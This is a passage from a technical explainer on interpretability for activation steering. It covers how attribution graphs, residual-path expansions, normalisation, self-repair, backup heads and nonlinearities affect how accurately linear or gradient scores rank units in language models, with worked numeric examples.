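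A likely explanation is that many influential features are needed for every prompt of this kind. A feature that promotes capitals in general helps the model output "Austin", but amplifying it doesn't favour Austin over Columbus. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change a company's founder to Facebook's, amplifying only the top one to ten features by influence failed at every strength they tried, and tended to produce generic question-answering text. Amplifying all 67 features in the labelled set worked. Calculating influence on the difference between two logits might help, because a feature that raises both equally has no direct link to the difference.

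Mazur and colleagues found a smaller benefit from graphs in an image model that tends to make objects such as stop signs red even when the prompt asks for another colour. They suppressed the model's "red" feature and three others. The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images when they picked the three from an attribution graph, and in 76.7% when they picked features that tend to be active alongside the red one. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but suppressing the graph-based features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%. The researchers picked the features by inspecting the graph, so the result supports using graphs to find candidates more than it supports the influence ranking.

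### Routes that the graph leaves out

With the attention weights fixed, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it copied from that token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows links from "Sally" to the output, but not the match between the two uses of "Aunt" that directed the head there.

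The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three features marking the correct option are crucial. Someone relying on the graph's influence scores could easily miss these features, although they are probably better steering targets than a feature that represents the letter.

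*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) introduces a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to add these interactions to the graphs. The calculation is harder because it has to consider pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key.

Error nodes also hide routes, because every path traced backward ends when it reaches one. Suppose the transcoder had no feature for d in the five-unit network. An error node would take d's share of 0.44, and b's influence would fall from 0.70 to 0.33 because its path through d would be missing. Unit a's influence would fall from 0.30 to 0.22. b's lead over a would be much smaller, even though the network itself had not changed.

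In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes also matter on ordinary inputs. In the image-side graphs that Mazur and colleagues built, features accounted for 46% of the target's explained input and error nodes for 30%.

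The graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, even if the model can answer only because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out the "can't answer" features by default, although turning them on might be an effective way to make the model decline. Comparing that graph with one for an invented name, such as "Michael Batkin", reveals these features.

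Before trusting a ranking, a researcher can check how much of the influence comes from error nodes and treat a large share as a warning. The graph doesn't show whether holding attention fixed makes the scores inaccurate. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the intervention with attention free to change and check whether the effect is still close to the prediction.

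## How do residual connections change the sum?

A unit's contribution to the residual stream stays there even if no later layer responds to it, so the unit has a direct path to the output as well as indirect paths through later layers. How much the indirect paths matter depends on how many layers follow the unit and whether they amplify or cancel its contribution.

### Expanding the product

Call any part of the network that reads the stream and adds its output back a block. Block $l$ turns $x$ into $x+f_l(x)$, so a small change $\delta$ in its input becomes $(I+J_l)\delta$, where $J_l$ is the Jacobian of $f_l$. The identity matrix $I$ carries the change past the block, and $J_l$ carries it through. For three blocks, multiplying out gives

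$$(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1)=I+(J_1+J_2+J_3)+(J_2J_1+J_3J_1+J_3J_2)+J_3J_2J_1.$$

With three residual blocks, the sum has eight terms, one for each path. One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A change can either skip or pass through each block, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this view of image classifiers. The full expansion from input to output is exact only when the blocks are linear, as *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) explains. With nonlinear blocks, it holds for slopes and therefore for small changes.

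Suppose a unit writes in direction $w$ and the target is the difference between two logits, which the model reads from the stream in direction $u$. Leaving out the final normalisation, the unit's total influence per unit of activation is

$$u^\top(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_{l+1})\,w,$$

where $l$ is the unit's own block. Its direct influence is just $u^\top w$. A unit in the last block has only the direct path, while a unit with ten blocks after it has 1,024 paths.

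*The Hydra Effect* notes one exception. A unit has a direct path to a prediction only if it acts on the token from which the model makes that prediction. A unit at an earlier token can affect the prediction only through at least one attention head, so its direct influence is zero, however strongly it writes to the residual stream.

### Amplification and correction

If the stream has one dimension and $J=0.1$ in each of three later blocks, a change of 1 grows to $1.1^3=1.331$. The direct path contributes 1, the paths through one block contribute 0.3 in total, those through two blocks 0.03, and the path through all three 0.001. Counting only the direct path therefore understates the effect by about a quarter.

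Now let $J=-0.5$, so that each block cancels half of what it receives. The total effect is $1 - 1.5 + 0.75 - 0.125 = 0.5^3 = 0.125$. The direct path alone gives 1, which is eight times too large. Adding just the one-block paths to it gives −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Summing the absolute values of all the terms gives 3.375, which is 27 times too large.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one unit writes 3 to the stream before the three blocks, and another writes 1 after them. A score based only on their output weights ranks the early unit first, 3 to 1. With $J=-0.5$, the early unit's total effect is 0.375, so the late unit has the larger effect. This may partly explain why projecting a feature onto the vocabulary described late features much better than early ones in Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's steering tests.

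In a real model, $J$ is a matrix, and its effect depends on the direction of the change. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured the Jacobian of each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first five layers, the most stretched direction grew about a million times as much as the least stretched one. This ratio fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the next fifteen layers and rose again to at least 100,000 in the last twelve. Equal changes to two units in the same layer can therefore have very different effects downstream.

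Negative responses do occur. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found layers whose Jacobians have strongly negative eigenvalues, so they partly cancel changes in certain directions. The paper concludes that a layer selectively corrects what the previous one wrote. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) disputes that the correction is selective, because the Jacobian shrank random directions about as much on the same model and text. It estimates that the largest source of this shrinkage in MLPs removes 10–47% of a direction per layer, so the example with $J=-0.5$ is slightly above that range.

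The dispute affects which units to choose. If a later layer shrinks every direction equally, output weights still rank units correctly within any one earlier layer, and only comparisons between layers are wrong. If it cancels some directions more than others, the ranking within a layer can change too.

### Short paths in image networks and transformers

Most of the $2^L$ paths pass through about half the blocks, but long paths may contribute little because they multiply many Jacobians. Veit and colleagues tested this on a 110-layer image classifier with 54 blocks. They sampled paths of each length, measured the gradient that reached the input along each one, and multiplied the average gradient size for each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

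They then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch of images, so most of its paths were that length. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Deleting blocks after training pointed the same way. Removing a single block hardly changed the error of a residual network, except where the block also reduced the image's resolution, while removing any layer of an older design without residual connections reduced accuracy to chance. With ten blocks gone, the residual network still had an error of about 0.2. (The paper says that about a millionth of the paths remain at that point, but $2^{-10}$ is about a thousandth.)

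The short paths that supply most of the sum still pass through several blocks. In the one-dimensional sum with 54 blocks and $J=0.27$, paths of 5 to 17 blocks supply over 95% of the total, much as in the image network, while the direct path, which skips every block, supplies less than 0.001%. The experiment used the size of each gradient and ignored its sign, so it doesn't show how much the paths cancelled.

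*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the pattern. When each block changes the stream only slightly, effects that require many blocks together become very small. Whether a language model meets this condition depends on the layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The size of the layers' outputs relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply, and grew again in the last few layers.

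The team also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs a good deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the current prediction about as strongly. So the late layers act largely independently of one another. *The Hydra Effect* reports a compatible pattern in a 32-layer Chinchilla model, where ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and ablating the last layers had only direct effects.

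Output weights are therefore a reasonable first guide to how units in the last part of a model affect the next token, but a poor guide for units near the start. Late units may still have little effect on later text. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, skipping one in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, except for a few layers at the very top. Changing a late unit at one token is thus unlikely to affect the rest of the answer unless the researcher repeats the change at every token.

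*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found the depth pattern in most of the protein models it examined, but in one, ESM3, skipping layers in the first half also tended to cause only small changes later.

Some researchers summarise all this as a model's "effective depth", a term with several definitions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) includes one based on the point where layers' updates stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) counts statistically distinguishable states of the stream. In models with 7 billion or more weights, this count is less than 5% of the number of layers, which the paper attributes to correlated updates, not to unused layers. Neither definition measures path length, so researchers can't use either to determine how many indirect routes they can safely leave out.

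### How normalisation links every unit

Transformers rescale the stream before each block reads it, and once more before calculating the logits. A common version, RMSNorm, is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)=\frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G,\qquad \sigma(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $G$ is a learned scaling of each one. Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, a unit that changes the stream also changes how strongly the model reads every other unit's contribution. For a small change $\delta z$, differentiating gives

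$$\delta\!\left(\frac{z}{\sigma}\right)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\delta z-\hat z\,(\hat z\cdot\delta z)\Big),$$

where $\hat z$ is the stream's direction scaled to length one. The second term removes the part of the change that lies along the stream. A change that lies entirely along the stream therefore has no effect on what the next block reads.

As a simplified example, dividing a two-dimensional stream of (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). A unit that adds 0.1 to the first coordinate changes the result to about (0.613, 0.790). The second coordinate falls even though the unit added nothing to it, and the first rises by about 0.013 instead of the 0.02 that a fixed denominator would give. An equally large addition in the stream's direction, (0.06, 0.08), leaves the result at (0.6, 0.8).

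The extra length does remain in the stream. Later blocks read the same normalised vector as before and write the same outputs, but those outputs now make up a slightly smaller share of the whole. This is why a small change along the stream has almost no effect on the logits, and not exactly none. (Large doses are another matter, because the formula holds only for small changes.)

A unit that writes in the direction the residual stream already points can have large output weights for the predicted token and still hardly change that token's logit. An ordinary backward pass accounts for this, but the usual calculation of a unit's direct effect does not, and neither do attribution graphs, because they hold the normalization denominators fixed.

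### When later layers compensate

Rushing and Nanda measure how much the rest of a model compensates for a removed head in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They define this self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

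One study removed attention heads one at a time from models of several families, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for Pythia-1B. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For some heads, the direct effect on a given token had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head, and removal sometimes improved the prediction.

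Normalisation explains part of the repair. If $S$ and $S'$ are the denominators before and after removal, and no later head or MLP responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and everything that remains counts for more. With a logit of 10, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31.

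Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. The two percentages are fractions of different quantities, and the interventions also differed. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a matched prompt, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream.

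Other compensation comes from units that were already opposing the head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's $-0.7x$, so the head's net effect is $0.3x$. A backward pass gives the correct total of 0.3 because it sums the direct path of 1 and the indirect path of −0.7, whereas the direct-effect score is wrong because it counts only the direct path. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP layer, though the neurons that contributed most of the compensation varied from prompt to prompt.

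Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated these sources on the recipient task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. After they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalisation.

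The first of those sources can restore at most 0.41 logits, because that is how much the suppressing heads were originally subtracting. A slope has no such limit, so the repair it predicts would keep growing with the damage.

Repair was also weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues found that when the removed heads had been supplying 0.5 logits, the smallest Pythia model they compared, with 410 million weights, made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. A correction factor measured on a small model would therefore be inaccurate for a large one.

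### Standing opposition or a backup that switches on?

A slope doesn't account for a backup that switches on only once the head is gone. Suppose a head contributes $x=1$ to a logit and a backup contributes $\max(0,\,0.5-x)$. The backup starts at zero with a slope of zero, so the head's total slope is 1. Removing the head makes the backup contribute 0.5, so the logit falls by 0.5 instead of the 1 that the slope predicts. The slope is exact if the researcher raises the head's output, or lowers it by no more than 0.5.

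Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation is standing opposition. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect. They moved those neurons in steps, or doses, from their normal activation towards their activation on the opposite statement. Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution reliably with the dose, and 52 of these worked against the neurons. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The response levelled off once the dose passed the neurons' activation on the opposite statement.

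That is good evidence that slopes can capture compensation over a model's normal range of activations. But the team chose the 81 units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, and tested only one kind of answer. In a check on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads within reach on the recipient task followed the same rule.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task in the same small model and emphasises backup heads. Removing the model's three main name-copying heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing the main heads while holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits.

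Scores from the intact model were poor at identifying those eight backup heads. The best had an AUC of 0.665, where AUC is the chance that a backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head and 0.5 is guessing. Comparing each head's ablation effect before and after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.941. Holding the normalisation denominators fixed raised it further, to 0.983, so normalisation did not make the backups stand out.

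This conflicts less with Ahmad and colleagues than it seems to. The backups as a group were already contributing before the removal, and an intact-model score can miss them because it measures how each head affects the output, not how the head responds to the main heads. To measure that response, a score would have to isolate the path from a main head through the backup. However, Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, slope and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant head.

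Redundancy can also distort comparisons across depth. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, on two algorithmic tasks, gradient scores overrated early components and underrated late ones relative to ablation. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one. But removing the overrated components together did 14 times as much damage as their separate ablations predicted. The early components may have looked unimportant partly because they were ablated one at a time.

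Gradients become more useful if the researcher recalculates them after the first change. Gong and colleagues compared gradient-based scores before and after removing the main heads and reached an AUC of 0.938, almost as good as measuring every ablation. The method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

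## How accurate is a linear score when a unit is pushed further?

A backward pass measures slopes at the network's current activations, but steering changes those activations. Suppose a route passes through a ReLU neuron whose total input is −1. The neuron's slope is zero, so the route adds nothing to a path-based score. Yet a push of 3 raises the input to 2 and the output from 0 to 2. The score can also overestimate an effect, as with a tanh neuron, whose output levels off at 1 and −1. At an input of 0 its slope is 1, so the score predicts that a push of 3 will raise the output by 3, but the output rises by only 0.995.

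The problem also occurs with smoother functions. A GELU neuron with an input of −1 has a slope of about −0.08, so the score implies that raising the input by 3 will lower the output by 0.25. The output instead rises by 2.11. Setting a neuron's activation directly bypasses that neuron's own nonlinear function, but the change still passes through similar functions in the neurons downstream.

The table shows how this can change a ranking. Units P, Q and R each reach the target through one neuron, which is linear with a slope of 0.5 for P, tanh for Q and ReLU for R. On prompt 1, the tanh neuron's input is 0 and the ReLU neuron's is −1. On prompt 2, their inputs are 2 and 1.

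| Unit | Slope, prompt 1 | Effect of a push of 0.1, prompt 1 | Effect of a push of 3, prompt 1 | Slope, prompt 2 | Effect of a push of 3, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Q | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On prompt 1, the slopes rank the units Q, P, R, which is the correct order for a push of 0.1 but the reverse of the correct order for a push of 3. On prompt 2, the slopes rank them R, P, Q. A score can therefore be accurate for small changes but not for large ones, and the ranking can change between prompts even if the score is accurate on each. Evidence for accuracy on small changes, accuracy on large changes, or a consistent ranking across prompts is weak evidence for the other two.

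### Gates and attention

The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated neurons. Each one calculates two numbers, $g$ and $v$, from the residual stream, passes $g$ through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by $v$. If we simplify by using a ReLU as that function, the output is $\max(0,g)\,v$. If $g$ and $v$ are both 1 and a push raises both by the same amount, the slope is 2. A push of 0.1 then raises the output by 0.21, close to the linear prediction of 0.2, but a push of 3 raises it by 15 instead of 6. If $g$ starts at −1 and $v$ is still 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the slope is zero, but a push of 3 raises the output from 0 to 8.

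A push can change which token an attention head copies from. Suppose a head is choosing between two tokens, and the first token's match score is higher by 2, so the second token's attention weight is 0.12. Each unit of push shifts the difference in scores by 1 in the second token's favour. The slope of the second token's weight is about 0.105 at the start, so the linear estimate for a push of 4 is 0.54. This is too low, because the actual weight is 0.88 and the head now copies mostly from the second token. For a push of 10, the estimate is 1.17, which is too high, because an attention weight can't exceed 1 and the actual value is just under that. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recalculating attention weights exactly.

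Saturation also occurs in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports one case in which the researchers gradually moved a link's activation toward its value on another prompt. The effect on the output levelled off partway, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

### A linear model of GPT-2

Even so, linear models of transformers do very well in some tests. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) treated the layers of GPT-2 as steps in time. For a concept such as toxicity, they found a direction at each layer by comparing average activations on two classes of text, then asked how much a push along each layer's direction would change the final layer's reading of the concept.

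For each prompt, the layers' Jacobians were calculated and reduced to 32 dimensions (GPT-2-large's residual stream has 1,280). One dimension was the concept direction, and the rest were directions that a push along it tends to excite in later layers. Multiplying the reduced matrices from the pushed layer to the last gives a predicted gain, which sums over all the paths that the 32 dimensions can represent.

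They then measured the gains on separate prompts by adding and subtracting 0.1 times the concept direction. In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset shown. The mean correlation rose from 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.81 in the medium one and 0.995 in the large one.

The test shows that 32 dimensions can capture the large model's response to small pushes. But the measured gain is an estimate of a slope, so the comparison can't show whether the slope predicts the effect of larger pushes. Subtracting the effect of a negative push from that of a positive one also cancels any part of the response proportional to the square of the dose. Agreement stayed high over a range of doses up to 0.5. That is still far smaller than Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's doses on Qwen, although the two models' streams may be on very different scales.

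The method also ranks layers along one direction, not individual units. Gains often change smoothly from one layer to the next, so ordering 36 layers is probably easier than ordering thousands of neurons in the same layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph pushed only the last token and held the others fixed. This is exact within one forward pass, because earlier tokens in GPT-2 can't attend to later ones, but it leaves out pushes at earlier tokens and effects on the rest of an answer. Three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, are weak evidence for a general trend, especially as most of the improvement came in the last step up in size.

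The linear model was also useful for dividing a push between layers. If layer $k$ has gain $h_k$, the doses that produce a change $\Delta y$ with the least energy (the smallest sum of squares) are

$$u_k=\frac{\Delta y\,h_k}{\sum_j h_j^2}.$$

Each layer gets a dose proportional to its gain. The same formula applies to units a and b in the five-unit network, whose gains on y are 0.1 and 0.8. Raising y by 1 takes an energy of 1.54 with the best division, 2.47 with equal doses and 100 with a alone. In Nettasinghe and Joseph's tests on the full GPT-2-large, equal doses often took two to five times as much energy as the calculated doses, and pushing only the last layer frequently took about ten times as much. They found the overall strength by trial, so only the proportions depended on the linear model.

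### How far do single neurons stay linear?

Most of the evidence for individual units comes from *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2025), which found a roughly linear relationship between an MLP neuron's activation and the model's output. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models factual questions with one-token answers, shifted the activation of one neuron at a time by up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct token. The models ranged from BERT, an early language model, to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights.

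A neuron counted as linear if the correlation between its shifts and the resulting changes in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts within ±2. In six of the models, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons met this threshold, but in Qwen2.5-7B only 65% did. Correlations were lower over wider ranges in every model.

Someone steering a model cares more about the neurons with the strongest effects. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in four of the models on the 100 neurons with the largest gradients for each prompt. The pass rate was 94% in the smaller Llama 2 and 88% in BERT-large, both slightly lower than for random neurons in the same models.

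A correlation of 0.95 is a lenient test of whether a linear score predicts effects accurately. If a token's probability grew in proportion to $e^{x/2}$ as a neuron shifted by $x$, the correlation over ±2 would be about 0.97, so the neuron would count as linear. But the slope at zero would predict that a push of 2 raises the probability by 100%, when it actually rises by 172%. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that larger models look more linear because each neuron has less influence. A neuron that hardly moves the output may stay linear for that reason alone, but it would be of little use for steering.

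The neuron empirical gradient is the slope of the fitted line. Its size correlated closely with that of the ordinary gradient from a backward pass (0.961 on average), but the signs often differed. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the sign of the neuron's current activation raised the correlation between the two gradients from −0.89 to 0.9998 in BERT-base and from 0.30 to 0.81 in the smaller Llama 2.

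Curvature can't explain such a reversal, because a nearly straight response has nearly the same slope at its start as it does overall. The correction would make sense if positive shifts in the experiments moved activations away from zero, but the paper describes them only as increases. Anyone who uses the correction should first check the signs with a few interventions.

### Steering with a linear controller

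*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses a linear model to steer much newer and larger language models. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering method that balances squared deviations from a target against the squared size of the inputs.

The method first finds a direction $v_k$ at each layer from two contrasting sets of prompts, then sets a target $\beta_k^*$ for how far the activation should lie along it. It calculates each layer's Jacobian at the average activation for prompts with the desired property. Working backward from the last layer, it uses the Jacobians to calculate a matrix $K_k$ for each layer, which takes into account how later layers will transform a push. While the model runs, the controller adds

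$$u_k=(\beta_k^*-v_k^\top z_k)\,K_kv_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the last token's activation at layer $k$. The term in brackets is the remaining distance to the target, so the controller pushes harder when earlier pushes have fallen short.

Calculating new Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues checked whether they could reuse one set. They compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, scoring the similarity of their strongest response directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models gave similar results.

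This evidence concerns stability across prompts, not large pushes. It is also weak evidence that the ranking of units is stable, because the score compares only the directions in which a layer responds, not which inputs cause the response. If a layer responded only to unit 1 on one prompt and only to unit 2 on another, but in the same direction both times, the score would be 1 even though the ranking had reversed.

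The paper deals with larger pushes by putting a limit on the error. Let $\phi_k$ be layer $k$, $\bar z_k$ the activation at which its Jacobian $A_k$ was calculated, and $\delta$ the distance from that activation. The part that the linear model misses is

$$r_k(\delta)=\phi_k(\bar z_k+\delta)-\phi_k(\bar z_k)-A_k\delta,\qquad \|r_k(\delta)\|\le\tfrac{1}{2}L_k\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $L_k$ measures how quickly the slopes change. Doubling the distance can therefore quadruple the error at one layer. The total error is at most the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the most that the later layers, with the controller running, can amplify it, plus terms for where the run starts and for using an average as the reference.

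The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_k$ from the largest value in a sample, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for other prompts. On adversarial prompts and Japanese ones, the bound became looser while the actual error stayed stable.

Steering reduced toxic continuations in Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12%. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.66%, which suggests that the linear predictions helped. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the simpler controller reduced toxicity more at modest targets. The Jacobians helped only at strong targets, where the simpler controller's text often became incoherent.

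These successes don't show that a single unit's score is accurate when that unit is pushed just as far. The controller remeasures the activation at every layer and corrects for errors in the linear model, but a single push to one neuron gets no such correction. The controller also slowed Llama-3-8B from about 47 to 34 tokens per second and needed 2 GB of extra memory to store the matrices.

### Averaging slopes along the change

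One way to handle a large push is to average the slope over the whole change instead of taking it only at the start. For a unit whose activation moves from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the exact effect on the output $F$ is

$$\Delta=\delta\int_0^1 F'(a+t\delta)\,dt.$$

In the opening ReLU example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the push and 1 for the rest. The average slope is two thirds, and multiplying it by the push size of 3 gives the correct effect of 2.

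The method also works for removing a unit's contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives an example equivalent to $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. At $x=1$ the slope is only 0.034, but lowering $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.993. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses a more extreme function, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose slope at $x=2$ is exactly zero. Lowering $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, which equals the average slope of one half times the distance of 2.

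In practice, researchers average a few samples. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends sampling at the middle of each step instead of at the end, because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps without extra computation. For the tanh neuron and a push of 3, the true value is 0.995. Three midpoint samples give 0.994, while three samples at the ends of the steps give 0.50.

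This method requires several backward passes for every unit. Zhang and Wang put the time at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with 8 billion or more weights. A faster version gradually moves the whole input from one prompt to another and records every unit's slope along the way. It can score all the units in a few passes, but each score describes a unit's share of a joint change, not the effect of pushing that unit alone.

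That share depends on the path (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). *IG2* (2024) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs. If $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$ along the whole path, $x_2$ gets a score of zero, even though raising $x_2$ far enough by itself would change the output. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that, in image classifiers, the parts of the path where the output barely changed contributed disproportionately to the scores. This can happen when the slopes for different inputs are large but cancel when added together.

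Zhang and Wang propose checking first which estimates need correcting. Their reliability score is

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the linear estimate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which says how fast the slopes change. A score near 1 means that curvature could change the effect as much as the estimate itself. Calculating it takes about three times as long as one backward pass.

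The check can miss saturation because it is computed only at the starting point. The tanh curve has no curvature at 0, so the reliability score is zero, the best possible value, even though the linear estimate is three times too large. For the ReLU neuron at −1, the estimate is zero, and Zhang and Wang would flag the unit, but their one-step correction is also zero. Their error bounds assume smooth functions, so they don't cover a ReLU. Splitting the push into three steps and correcting each one gives an estimate of 1.10 for the tanh neuron.

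### Testing at the intended dose

The most direct remedy is to intervene at the planned dose. This finite-difference test doesn't assume linearity, but it requires a separate run for every unit, prompt and dose, so testing 500 candidate units at three doses on 100 prompts takes 150,000 runs. Zhao and colleagues needed 100 runs for each combination of neuron, token and prompt to fit their lines.

Positive and negative doses need separate tests. For the ReLU neuron at −1, a push of 3 raises the output by 2 and a push of −3 does nothing. The average slope across both pushes is one third, which wrongly predicts a rise of 1 for the first and a fall of 1 for the second. At very small doses, rounding errors can be as large as the effect.

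### Recalculating for each prompt

A slope that is exact on one prompt can be misleading on the next, as when saturation changed the ranking of the neurons in Moon's network. Recalculating the scores for each prompt takes only one backward pass, so it is usually the remedy that needs the least compute. It is harder to apply when someone has to choose the units before seeing the prompts.

Changing the prompt sometimes changes only the size of the scores. Zhao and colleagues found that adding worked examples to a prompt made neuron gradients 5.36 times as large on average across 22 tasks. If every gradient grew by the same factor, the scores would still rank the units in the same order, but the right amount to push each unit would change.

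They also tested whether neurons selected for one version of a task worked on another. The task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the team used the neurons' gradients to predict the answer. Neurons selected with one set of instructions or examples worked almost as well with others, but much less well when the answer words changed. This is encouraging for reusing neurons when the target stays fixed, though the team only used them to predict answers and did not steer with them.

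Averaging scores over prompts can also hide a unit's effects. A unit that raises the target by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average score of zero. It is also better to average the finished scores than the link strengths. If both links on a two-link path have a strength of 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, the path's strengths are 0 and 4, which average 2, but multiplying the links' average strengths gives 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph averaged their predicted gains for this reason.

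### Pushing several units at once

A linear score adds up the effects of separate units, which can give the wrong answer for a gated neuron, whose output is the product $gv$. Suppose one unit raises $g$, another raises $v$, and both $g$ and $v$ start at zero. Pushing either unit alone leaves the output at 0, but pushing both by 1 raises it to 1. Ranking units by slope or by intervening on each one separately would put both of these units last.

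The interaction between units $i$ and $j$ is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_i-\Delta_j\approx\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$ says how much pushing one unit changes the slope of the other. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out of their correction because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of units. For a shortlist of 20, testing all 190 pairs is practical. However, a shortlist based on separate tests would already have excluded both units in the gated example.

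Interactions between neurons make the predictions less accurate for larger groups, but the predictions are still useful. Zhao and colleagues shifted up to 4,096 random neurons together and compared the change in probability with the sum of the separate predictions. With shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation stayed at 0.7 or above in both models. With shifts of up to 2, it fell to just above 0.5 for the largest group in the smaller Llama 2. Neurons that a researcher selects for the same behaviour probably interact more than random ones, since they are more likely to feed the same later units.

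Recalculating the slopes after each push reveals some of these interactions and requires one backward pass per step. Once the first unit has raised $g$ to 1, the slope for $v$ is 1 and the second unit appears in the ranking. The researcher still needs another reason to push the first unit, because its slope was zero.

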